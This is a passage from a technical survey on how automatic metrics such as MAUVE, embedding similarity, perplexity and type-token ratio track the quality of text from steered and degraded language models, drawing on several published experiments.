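With GPT-2, the default model, MAUVE's score barely changed when ten random tokens came at the start of the text, but it dropped almost to zero when they came at the end. MAUVE represents each text by the vector at its final token. He and colleagues found that GPT-2 relies mostly on the tokens just before the current one, so its final vector mainly describes the ending. RoBERTa relies heavily on certain tokens wherever they appear, so an early error still affects its final vector.

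The default version is therefore a useful complement to scores that average over a text. Loops late in many answers, which seq-rep-4 can miss, could change the MAUVE score greatly. MAUVE would probably not detect an answer that begins with nonsense and then recovers.

The size of the drop is also a poor measure of how bad the damage is. With ten random tokens at the end of each text, the score was 0.005, almost the minimum, although about 96% of each text was still good human prose. The tokens probably moved nearly every paragraph into clusters that contained no undamaged text. Once that has happened, further damage cannot lower the score much.

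The truncation test shows the same effect. When He and colleagues cut off the ends of paragraphs, the GPT-2 version's score dropped sharply after the smallest cut, then stayed about level as they removed more. The undamaged paragraphs all ended with a complete sentence, so even a small cut may have given the texts an unusual ending. A healthy model that stops mid-sentence at a token limit could lose points in the same way, unless the researcher cuts the human texts to the same length. The RoBERTa version handled truncation correctly.

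The GPT-2 and RoBERTa versions both failed to detect sentences switched within a paragraph, even though switching disturbs the order of events. In He and colleagues' test, the last sentence stayed in place, so the ending showed no sign of the change. Pimentel and colleagues' exchange of first halves was easier to detect, probably because it mixed sentences from unrelated texts. The ELECTRA version did detect the switched sentences. ELECTRA learns by spotting tokens that another model has replaced, which may make its embeddings more sensitive to errors. It also had the highest correlations with the human ratings (0.976, 0.857 and 0.976 for the three questions), but its lead over GPT-2 on "human-like" amounts to one swap of adjacent places in the ranking.

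With ELECTRA as the embedding model, MAUVE has the opposite problem and penalizes missing articles and prepositions much more than other metrics do. He and colleagues suggest recalibrating it. Because the embedding model affects whether MAUVE detects a missing "the", a study that reports a MAUVE score should name that model.

Researchers who generate artificial data to protect private records have run into the same issue. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023) found that MAUVE predicted the usefulness of the data much better with Sentence-T5 embeddings than with BERT embeddings. But *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) counts Sentence-T5 among the relatively weak embedding models that can inflate scores and hide differences in quality. It also criticizes the common practice of embedding only the first 128 or 256 tokens, because damage after that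 point doesn't affect the score.

MAUVE scores from different studies are not comparable when the settings differ. *ELF* (2026), which presents a new kind of text generator, reports a best score of 0.831 using ModernBERT embeddings, the first 512 tokens of each text and a million human texts. GPT-2 XL scored 0.940 under Pillutla and colleagues' settings, but this does not show that the ELF generator's output is worse. For the same reason, no fixed MAUVE value can be used as a general threshold for detecting degraded text.

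### A conflict with human preference

In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu (2022) found that MAUVE and human readers clearly disagreed about two ways of choosing tokens with GPT-2 XL. Contrastive decoding favors tokens to which a large model assigns much higher probability than a small model does. Contrastive search uses one model and penalizes candidate tokens whose internal vectors are similar to those of earlier tokens, which discourages repetition.

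Four native speakers read pairs of continuations for 150 openings and decided which one a human was more likely to have written, considering how coherent, fluent and informative the text was.

| Type of text | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | Readers preferring decoding | Readers preferring search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.92 | 0.84 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 0.91 | 0.78 | 33.0% | 65.0% |
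| Stories | 0.93 | 0.85 | 32.0% | 67.0% |

Contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE for all three types of text, but readers preferred contrastive search about two to one. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences.

That conclusion is weaker because Su and Xu, following an earlier study, computed MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of continuations that were up to 256 tokens long. Readers could therefore see damage outside the text that MAUVE scored. In one example, contrastive decoding's account of a Korean War battle ended by repeating the word "company" many times. Computing MAUVE on the full texts would show how much of the conflict remains.

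Part of the disagreement might well remain, because readers' judgments and MAUVE measure different things. A reader compares two texts and cannot tell whether a method covers the whole range of human writing. A method that always writes clear, conventional prose could win most of these comparisons and still get a lower MAUVE score for leaving out other kinds of writing. MAUVE scores did match readers' preferences for other methods. Contrastive decoding beat nucleus sampling on both measures for all three types of text. Texts made by always choosing the most probable token also got very low MAUVE scores, from 0.03 to 0.14.

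### Steered and chat-trained models

MAUVE requires human texts that show what the model should have written, and for a steered model such texts may not exist. Macocco and colleagues left MAUVE out of their comparison of steering methods for this reason. To judge a model steered towards carrots, they would have needed human writing about carrots in every context and style in which the model might legitimately mention them, which would be difficult and expensive to collect.

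Using ordinary human text instead would count successful steering as damage. Suppose the first cluster in the two-cluster example contains texts about food and the second contains everything else. A model steered towards food might write excellent prose and put 90% of its texts in the first cluster. It would score 0.67, the same as an unsteered model that had lost much of its variety. Like the carrot count, the score could change with α long before the text breaks down.

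MAUVE can compare any two collections of text, so a researcher could replace the human texts with outputs from the unmodified model, prompted to write about the same concept. The score would then measure how much the steered outputs differ from the prompted ones instead of from human writing, and any faults in the prompted outputs would become part of the standard.

Chat-trained models raise a similar difficulty because their developers want answers that are more polite, better organized and more accurate than typical web text, so some distance from human writing is intended. Small habits could also have a large effect with the default GPT-2 embeddings. If a chatbot ended every answer with the same offer of further help, most of its answers might fall into clusters of their own, much as the paragraphs that ended in ten random tokens did. Human answers to the same prompts would make a fairer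 comparison than general web text, but they would not remove the problem of small habits.

There appears to be no published test of MAUVE on deliberately over-steered models. The experiments by Pillutla, Pimentel, He, Su and their co-authors used altered human text or models that continue a passage, mostly GPT-2, so they do not show how the score behaves on chatbot answers. The nearest recent evidence comes from research on generating artificial versions of private records, where the output can be compared with the real records. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tests whether models can learn facts from artificial text generated with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. On one of its datasets, this text lost many of the facts but still resembled the original collection, and its MAUVE score stayed relatively high. Models trained on it answered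 far fewer questions correctly than models trained on artificial text made without the noise.

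## Embedding similarity as a coherence score

MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so it cannot show whether a particular answer is off-topic for its prompt. To check single answers, researchers often compare embeddings and call the result a coherence score. Coherence can mean that an output stays on its prompt or that its sentences follow from one another, and each meaning has its own score. Both scores mainly measure shared topic. They fall when the subject changes, but they rise when text repeats itself in a loop and barely change when it contradicts itself.

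### Two scores for two kinds of coherence

Prompt similarity is the cosine between the embedding of the prompt p and that of the whole output y:

prompt similarity = e(p) · e(y) / (‖e(p)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

Neighbouring-sentence similarity needs a separate embedding for each of the output's m sentences. It averages the cosines of the m − 1 adjacent pairs:

neighbouring-sentence similarity = 1/(m − 1) · Σ_(i=1…m−1) cos(e_i, e_(i+1))

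Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the prompt's embedding is (3, 4) and the output's is (4, 3), the prompt similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If the output has three sentences with embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the cosines between neighbouring sentences are 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7.

An output can stay on topic even if its sentences don't connect with each other, as when a prompt about bakeries gets a list of unconnected facts about them. It can also be well connected but off topic, as when the same prompt gets a well-told story about carrots. In *CoheSentia* (2023), raters marked what was wrong with individual sentences in machine-written stories. Among the stories with the lowest coherence score, 98% had at least one sentence that did not connect with the others, but only 41% had an irrelevant one.

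Some papers use "coherence" to mean a likelihood-based score instead of embedding similarity. *GUARD* (2025) defines it as the average log probability of the output's tokens given the prompt. This is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so it also gives loops high scores. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) uses a likelihood-based score too, and attributes the high coherence of methods that search for the most probable text to repetition in their outputs.

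### Loops, refusals and good answers in other words

The loop scores close to the maximum on neighbouring-sentence similarity. Its two complete sentences are identical, so their cosine is 1, and only the unfinished "The carrot" lowers the average. The other single test texts have one sentence each, so there are no neighbours to compare and a program must assign a default value. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) measures a text's semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity of all its sentence pairs. Its program gives a one-sentence text a diversity of 0, the same as a perfect loop.

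Looping text can also score high on similarity to the prompt. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) had models continue the first 32 words of a passage for 256 tokens, then measured how similar each continuation was to its prompt. The table shows GPT-2 XL's results on Wikipedia. The middle column is the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4, so a value near 0 means heavy repetition.

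| Method of choosing tokens | Variety of n-grams | Prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive search | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Contrastive decoding, improbable tokens allowed | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The looping text scored higher than the nucleus-sampled text because a model that keeps repeating a sentence never changes the subject. The last method produced badly broken text, with a perplexity of about 200,000, and its similarity to the prompt fell sharply.

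Li and colleagues asked raters which continuation stayed on topic. On these passages, the raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling by 71% to 20%, which agrees with the score, but they did not judge the looping text. Su and Xu's readers also considered fluency and information, and they preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding, the reverse of the order in the table.

Chatbot prompts are harder for this score because they are usually requests, not the opening of the text. Suppose the prompt is "How can I keep bread fresh?" The refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't explain how to keep bread fresh" repeats most of the question, while the useful answer "Slice the loaf and freeze it" shares no words with it. The refusal could score higher even though an embedding model should recognize that a loaf is bread. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding models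 built for search favoured short, literal matches over text containing the answer. The models also gave a relevant sentence a lower score when the rest of its document followed it, so a thorough answer may score lower than a brief one.

### Contradictions, scrambled words and falsehoods

If the healthy sentence were followed by "We did not walk past the bakery at dawn, and we bought no rolls," the similarity between the two would be high because both are about the same errand, even though the second denies the first. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the cosine to 0.98.

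*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned an embedding model on artificial examples of negation and hedging, which significantly improved its results on negation tests without making it much worse on general ones.

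Word order also has little effect on similarity scores. *Out of Order* (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in each pair and gave the pairs to models trained to rate similarity. The distribution of ratings was much the same as for the intact pairs. The word salad would therefore probably score close to the healthy sentence on prompt similarity.

The false sentence keeps the bakery, the dawn and the two warm rolls, so its embedding should also stay close to that of a prompt about them. Some false statements may even score higher because of their wording. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) found that eight search models ranked passages higher if they contained the answer that was likely according to the model, even if the passage stated the wrong relation. For a question about where a woman was born, a passage saying she died in the likely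 city could outrank one naming her real birthplace.

In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged the same 500 passages in many ways and used MiniLM embeddings to measure how far each damaged collection lay from a collection of human texts. They also tested their own metric, CHORD. For CHORD, they prompted a 27-billion-parameter language model to sum up each passage in one word, considering its coherence and the order of its ideas, and used the model's internal vector as the embedding. The table gives each distance as the number of standard deviations from the average difference between two samples of human text.

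| Change to the passages | MiniLM | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Contradiction | 0.0 | 84.3 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Sentences reordered | −0.3 | 358 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 0.4 | 740 |
| Topic drift | 4.9 | 79.7 |
| Sentences repeated | 18.9 | 857 |
| Broken transitions | 33.3 | 331 |
| Sentences from unrelated documents | 62.5 | 1,082 |

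MiniLM responded to repetition and to material from outside the topic, such as the claim in one of the broken transitions that the moon is made of green cheese. MiniLM hardly responded to contradictions or changes of order. The contradictions affected at most three sentences per passage, which makes them harder to detect, but the reordering and shuffling affected every suitable sentence.

CHORD's results show that a model's internal vectors can contain the missing information. A version with 0.8 billion parameters also detected every kind of damage in the test, and it processed 500 texts in 4.4 seconds on one data-centre chip. But CHORD compares collections rather than scoring single outputs, and Liu and colleagues built the test around the failures CHORD was designed to detect.

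### Sentence order and human ratings

Neighbouring-sentence similarity depends only weakly on sentence order. Reversing the sentences leaves the score unchanged, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Random shuffling does change it. Averaged over all possible orders, the score equals the mean similarity of all sentence pairs. In the three-sentence example, that is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.47, compared with 0.7 in the original order. In an answer that stays on one topic, distant sentences may be almost as similar as neighbours. If neighbours average 0.50 and all pairs average 0.47, shuffling lowers the score by only 0.03 on average.

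A cohesive text can be nonsense even with its sentences in their original order. *Similarity between Words Computed by Spreading Activation on an English Dictionary* used links between dictionary entries instead of embeddings. One of its examples starts "I saw a lion. A lion belongs to the cat family" and continues "My family keeps a pet". This text scored 0.56 for cohesion, higher than a coherent text about a typist (0.50).

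Steen and Markert (2022), in *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, compared automatic scores with experts' coherence ratings of news summaries by 17 systems. They measured agreement using Kendall correlation, which, without ties, is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. One of the scores, GRUEN, combines grammar, redundancy and "focus", the similarity of neighbouring sentences calculated from word embeddings.

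At the system level, focus alone reached 0.49. Counting capital letters reached 0.42, because only three systems produced any and those systems tended to write well. GRUEN as a whole reached 0.72 between systems but only 0.18 between summaries from the same system, where a human annotator reached 0.75. Given an original summary and a version with its sentences shuffled, GRUEN picked the original 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

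Steen and Markert trained a classifier to recognize shuffled summaries, and it was right 93% of the time on that test. But its correlation with the ratings within a system was only 0.26. One reason may be that randomly shuffled text does not resemble poorly organized human writing, as *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018) notes.

*Neural Embeddings for Text* (2022) also found weak agreement between embedding similarity and coherence ratings. Similarities from five existing embedding models had Spearman correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23 with coherence ratings of summaries, compared with 0.72 to 0.86 with human ratings of how similar two sentences were, which is the task the models were built for.

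Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, asked 36 people how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at 31 places in chatbot answers. Their embedding score was the sum of the advertisement category's similarities to the sentences before and after the insertion point, minus the similarity between those two sentences. Its Spearman correlation with the average ratings was 0.27 using a small embedding model and 0.31 using one about thirteen times larger. LLM judges reached 0.55 to 0.67, but they had an advantage because they received the prompt and the whole answer, while the embedding score used only the category and two sentences.

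Embeddings can still rank models well. Pillutla and colleagues used human judgments to rank eight GPT-2 settings by how much sense their text made. Liu and colleagues found that MiniLM distance from human text had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with that ranking. As in the summary study, the score did not have to detect contradictions or disorder to rank systems well.

### Geometric measures

Other measures describe the shape formed by the vectors inside a language model as it reads a text. At each layer, the tokens' vectors form a matrix. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how strongly the vectors extend in each independent direction. Two common measures are

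effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

maximum explainable variance = σ₁² / Σ_i σ_i²

Effective rank resembles the Vendi Score but describes the tokens of one text instead of a set of outputs. If the singular values are 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2 and the maximum explainable variance is 0.5. If they are 3 and 1, one direction dominates, so the effective rank falls to 1.75 and the maximum explainable variance rises to 0.9. A related measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many numbers are needed to describe where the vectors lie.

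Yusupov and colleagues tested eight geometric measures, using six models to process the texts. Some of the measures mainly tracked text length. After adjustment for length, most of their correlations with perplexity, compression and other text scores were weaker than 0.3. Two estimates of intrinsic dimension showed the clearest link, a correlation of about 0.54 with vocabulary variety, which can be measured with less computation by counting words. On human text, the choice of model, rather than the text, accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the measures.

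Yusupov and colleagues also examined damage from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. One estimate of intrinsic dimension fell clearly for a Mistral model at 2 bits but did not distinguish a Llama model at 4 bits from its full-precision version. The two cases involve different models, so the number of bits may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers consider failure detection the most promising use of these measures. A rise in intrinsic dimension could also be a warning, because in earlier work they cite, randomized text had a higher intrinsic dimension than normal text.

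### When a rise or a fall means damage

The same model can produce text whose sentences are too similar on one task and too dissimilar on another. Yusupov and colleagues had eight models write scientific abstracts from titles and simplify existing abstracts. Phi-3-mini had the poorest vocabulary on both tasks, and in a separate test a judge rated only 5% of its answers truthful, compared with 68% to 79% for six other models. The table shows the study's diversity scores converted to the average similarity between all the sentences of a text.

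| Task | Phi-3-mini | The other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from a title | 0.33 | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Simplifying an abstract | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.41 |

A rule has to flag low similarity to catch the first problem and high similarity to catch the second. Part of the high value may come from empty or one-sentence outputs, which the program assigns a diversity of 0.

A fixed limit would not work either, because normal values depend on the kind of text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL's looping stories had an average prompt similarity of 0.49, while its nucleus-sampled news articles averaged 0.60. An upper limit low enough to catch the looping stories would also reject the news articles.

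Running the unmodified model on the same prompts, with the same embedding model and similar output lengths, gives a range to compare against. If 95% of its answers have a similarity between neighbouring sentences of 0.3 to 0.6, an answer at 0.95 may be a loop, and one at 0.1 may have changed the subject several times. An unusually high similarity to the prompt can come from a copied question or a refusal that restates it, and an unusually low one can come from off-topic or badly broken text.

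An average similarity score can hide both looping and drifting. If half of a damaged model's answers loop and score 0.8, and the other half drift and score 0.1, the average is 0.45, in the middle of the normal range. Counting the answers above and below that range would reveal both problems. For a steered model, low similarity to the prompt needs a second check, because a model successfully steered toward carrots can answer a prompt about places with a good paragraph about carrots, which will score low.

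## Over-steered models: which scores follow judged quality

In steered models, simple repetition counts have followed judged quality more closely than perplexity has, although perplexity is the usual fluency check in steering research. However, most of the damage in the relevant experiments was repetition, which these counts measure directly. They miss the invented facts and aimless rambling that steering can also produce, often at strengths too low to cause repetitive loops.

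### Eight models, sixty concepts

Macocco and colleagues made the most direct comparison of judged quality with scores that take little compute. They used three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion. Each model came in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has learned to answer requests. They steered all eight models towards 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf and the colour green, in five ways. One was a prompt such as "You are an expert of carrots", and another was fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept. The other three changed the models' activations. CAA adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept, ITI adds a vector taken from a classifier that tells the two apart, and Linear AcT rescales and shifts the activations to resemble those for text about the concept.

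Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens, from short prompts such as "Describe a place". The eight models were each tested with five methods and unmodified, which gave 48 combinations of model and condition. Macocco and colleagues averaged each score over the texts and concepts in each combination, then correlated its 48 averages with an LLM judge's average scores.

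The judge graded fluency, presence of the concept and instruction following separately, each from 0 to 2. To check the judge, the researchers divided 1,200 continuations among themselves and graded them without knowing which model or method had produced each one. On fluency, the judge and the human rater gave the same grade to 1,004 of the 1,188 texts in the final count (85%) and differed by two points on only 15. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.62 because most of the texts shared one fluency grade.

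| Cheap score | Judge's grade | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Fluency | 0 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Instruction following | 0.83 |
| Similarity to the concept's name | Presence of the concept | 0.97 |

### Why perplexity failed and the type-token ratio worked

Five of the example texts that Macocco and colleagues published explain most of the difference. The perplexities are theirs, and the type-token ratios come from counting the words.

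| Text | Words | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 18 | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 24 | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| A fact about London's population | 15 | 14.4 | 1.00 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit | 21 | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 7 | 50.3 | 0.86 |

As expected, the loop has the lowest perplexity, but the plain sentences come close to it. A short, grammatical question has the highest. The type-token ratio clearly separates the loop from everything else.

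Fine-tuning caused the opposite problem, good text with high perplexity. When Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sentences about socks and asked it to describe a sound, it wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The unusual wording raises the perplexity, but 12 of the 13 words are distinct, so the phrase has a good type-token ratio.

The correlation of 0.81 probably still overstates how well the type-token ratio detects damage, partly because the judge and the human raters followed instructions that gave "repetitive" as an example of text that deserves the lowest fluency grade. A repetition score was bound to match their grades fairly well.

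Another reason is the mix of models. Steering hardly worked on the instruction-tuned models, so their texts stayed fluent, with average grades close to 2. Their texts also tended to be shorter, which raises the type-token ratio, and to use a richer vocabulary. If the 24 instruction-tuned averages all ranked above the 24 base averages on both fluency and type-token ratio, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.75 even with random order inside each group. A score that only distinguished the two kinds of model would therefore come close to the reported figure. A separate correlation for the base models, where most of the damage occurred, would be more informative.

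The same mix of base and instruction-tuned models may have made perplexity a worse guide to fluency. Macocco and colleagues note that perplexity was higher for the instruction-tuned models because their texts were short, which gave the scoring model little context, and used more complex wording. The more fluent models therefore tended to have higher perplexity, which could have cancelled out an opposite trend among the base models.

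The results also apply only to averages over short texts. Macocco and colleagues checked continuations of 300 tokens and found negligible relative changes, but they report no test of whether the type-token ratio can flag a single broken text. They also doubt it would be sensitive enough for future steering methods that do subtler damage than repeating the target concept. They suggest improving steering methods by training for a high type-token ratio, but this is risky because word salad scores a perfect 1.0, so training could raise the ratio without improving the text.

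### Scores that rise when steering succeeds

Similarity to the concept's name was an excellent substitute for the judge's grade, but it measures only whether the concept is present. In Macocco and colleagues' examples, the carrot loop scored 0.60, while the two sensible sentences about carrots scored 0.54. A researcher who used this score alone to set the steering strength would tend to pick one that produces loops.

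The average similarity between a model's outputs also rose as the concept became more present. This is partly intended, since texts about carrots resemble one another more than texts on arbitrary topics do. The sensible carrot text and the carrot loop had a similarity of 0.47, compared with −0.06 for the texts about London and the rabbit. A drop in embedding diversity is therefore weak evidence of mode collapse in a steered model. As with MAUVE, an unsteered model prompted to write about the same concept would be a fairer comparison.

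The 0.83 result for prompt similarity depends on less reliable grades, because the judge's kappa with the human raters on instruction following was only 0.46. The largest group of disagreements was 176 texts that the judge graded 2 and the humans graded 1. Most of these texts restated the prompt or defined its terms. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", one model defined the word "belief".

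Embedding similarity favours the same kind of text as the judge. A definition of sound scored 0.66 against the prompt "Describe a sound", while a proper answer about the printing press scored only 0.49 against "Tell about an innovation". The score therefore correlates with the judge's grades partly because both share a bias, and its correlation with human grades might be lower.

The published averages and standard deviations also give a rough estimate of how well prompt similarity separates individual texts. If the scores follow bell curves, a text the judge graded 2 for instruction following has a higher prompt similarity than one graded 0 about 95% of the time, but higher than one graded 1 only about 74% of the time. Prompt similarity can therefore detect most answers that ignore the prompt, but it is much less useful for detecting partial failures.

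### Coherence can collapse while benchmark scores hold steady

Researchers often check steered models with standard benchmarks as well as perplexity. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, compared both with judged coherence. They steered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist and unconfident). Each steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations when prompted for the persona and when prompted for its opposite. GPT-4.1-mini graded the coherence of 200 responses per persona from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged five runs.

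Strong steering damaged coherence in both directions, but adding the vector did so sooner and more steeply than subtracting it. The other measures mostly failed to show this:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucinating, even at strengths where the text had fallen apart. A multiple-choice question requires almost no writing, so a model can pass it and still be unable to finish a paragraph.
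- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths.
- Perplexity, which Izawa and colleagues measured with the unsteered model, rose by a similar amount in both directions for Qwen, although adding the vector did much more harm. For Llama, it rose markedly when they added the vector and roughly followed the loss of coherence.

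Izawa and colleagues did not report a repetition score, but their sample outputs from Qwen suggest that such a score would have caught some of the damage. The table gives coherence grades for two series of samples. In one, the humorous model explains how to recycle household items, and in the other, the "loser" model advises someone who has missed a deadline.

| Steering strength | Coherence, humorous | Coherence, "loser" |
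|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 45.6 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 10.7 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 37.1 |

At strengths of 2.0 and above, much of the humorous text consists of the word "like", so any repetition count should flag it. At 1.0, its coherence has already fallen to 45.6, but the text is a series of confused film jokes with varied wording. The "loser" text never loops, and even at 2.5 it is a long, resigned ramble with almost no repeated phrases, so a repetition count would probably pass it.

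Whether that ramble is damaged is partly a matter of opinion, because a defeated tone with many hesitations suits the persona. Three people checked the judge by choosing the more coherent of two responses. They agreed with it in 92% of cases overall, and in every case for the sycophantic, humorous and passionate personas, but in only 80% for "evil" and "loser". The pairs were easy to compare because the judge had graded one response above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The check therefore supports the judge's grades on severe collapse but provides little evidence about smaller differences.

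The raters also noticed that incoherent responses often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. A simple program could count capitals and line breaks, but most repetition counts ignore them.

The two judges also graded different qualities. Macocco and colleagues told theirs to ignore coherence and relevance when grading fluency. Izawa and colleagues told theirs to give a low grade if an answer showed signs of confusion about the question. The humorous model's text at strength 1.0 might score fairly well under the first instructions and poorly under the second. A high correlation between the type-token ratio and fluency therefore doesn't imply a high correlation between the ratio and coherence.

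### Invented facts come before loops

The effects of moderate steering are easier to see in summaries, because a reader can compare each one with its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. The steering vectors changed the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability, at strengths from −5 to 5.

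Quality got worse in two stages. First, the models invented facts that fitted the direction of steering. For example, one article reported criticism of the airline Finnair on social media over its response to the shooting down of flight MH17, but a summary steered towards positive sentiment said that people had praised the airline. Then, at higher strengths, the summaries turned into repeated words associated with the vector. Steering strongly towards toxicity produced a single swear word over and over, and steering strongly away from it produced "and and and". Larger models withstood stronger steering.

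To count the invented facts, Braun and colleagues had people look for contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting.

| Model and vector | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Steering for sentiment added more contradictions than steering for readability, probably because a cheerful summary of bad news has to change the content. The samples are small, so a difference of one or two contradictions could easily be chance. But the smaller model's contradictions rose from 4 to 9 or 10, and neither a repetition count nor perplexity is likely to detect this damage, because a sentence saying an airline was praised is as varied and predictable as one saying it was criticized.

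Braun and colleagues also compared distinct-2 with grades from an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, which scored 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for fluency and for faithfulness to the source. The steering vector was probably the one for readability, because the judge's separate grade for simplicity rose from 0.02 to above 0.9 as the steering strength increased.

| Steering strength | Judged fluency | Distinct-2 | Judged faithfulness |
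|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Distinct-2 follows judged fluency closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 over the 11 steering strengths. A distinct-2 cut-off of 0.8 would separate the settings with a fluency of at least 0.93 from those at 0.72 or below. This is good evidence that distinct-2 can show where the average text begins to break down.

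Distinct-2 also has a correlation of 0.94 with judged faithfulness, although it is calculated without the source article. Both fall as steering gets stronger in either direction, so they correlate whether or not distinct-2 responds to false statements. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that distinct-2 can detect invented facts.

At low steering strengths, distinct-2 can fall even when the output isn't degraded. Fluency was highest at a strength of 0.5, but distinct-2 was 0.88 there, down from 0.93 without steering. Braun and colleagues explain elsewhere in their study that simpler language repeats more words because it uses a smaller vocabulary. The small drop at 0.5 could therefore mean that the steering worked.

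### Using a damage rule to choose the strength

Repetition and diversity scores can also affect which steering settings researchers choose. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards particular verb tenses, such as the future, and aspects, such as the progressive ("is driving"). They called an output degenerate if it had no verb, repeated too many n-grams, or contained too few different n-grams. Their main measure was the share of outputs that had the intended grammar and were not degenerate. For each task and method, they tried every layer with a range of strengths and reported the setting with the highest share.

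Excluding degenerate outputs is better than counting every output with the right grammar as a success, because an output that loops can still be in the future tense. On the single test texts, such a rule should flag the carrot loop for repetition, depending on where its limits are set. It would pass the false sentence and the word salad, which contains two verbs and no repeated words.

Choosing the best setting by such a rule can favour one whose damage the rule misses. Suppose a moderate strength gives 70 outputs out of 100 with the right tense, all of them sound. A higher strength gives 95 with the right tense, but 10 of those are loops and 20 are word salad. The rule removes only the loops, so the higher strength scores 85 against 70, although only 65 of its outputs are both sound and in the right tense. Klerings and colleagues also report the relative change in perplexity, which would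 help to reveal the word salad in this example. Reading a sample of outputs from the chosen setting would be a more general safeguard.

### Can perplexity follow one method but fail to compare several?

In some experiments, perplexity rises steadily as steering increases, which seems to conflict with the correlation of 0. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with a fixed probability instead of steering every token. When they steered Gemma-2 2B away from toxic language, GPT-2's perplexity on the text and the share of three-word and four-word runs that recurred both rose steadily as they raised this probability.

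One possible explanation is that perplexity tracks the damage within any one method but starts at a different level for each method. The made-up figures below show how this could happen.

| Method | Strength | Judged fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | Low | 1.9 | 6 |
| Plain style | Medium | 1.5 | 9 |
| Plain style | High | 1.0 | 14 |
| Ornate style | Low | 2.0 | 20 |
| Ornate style | Medium | 1.8 | 26 |
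| Ornate style | High | 1.6 | 35 |

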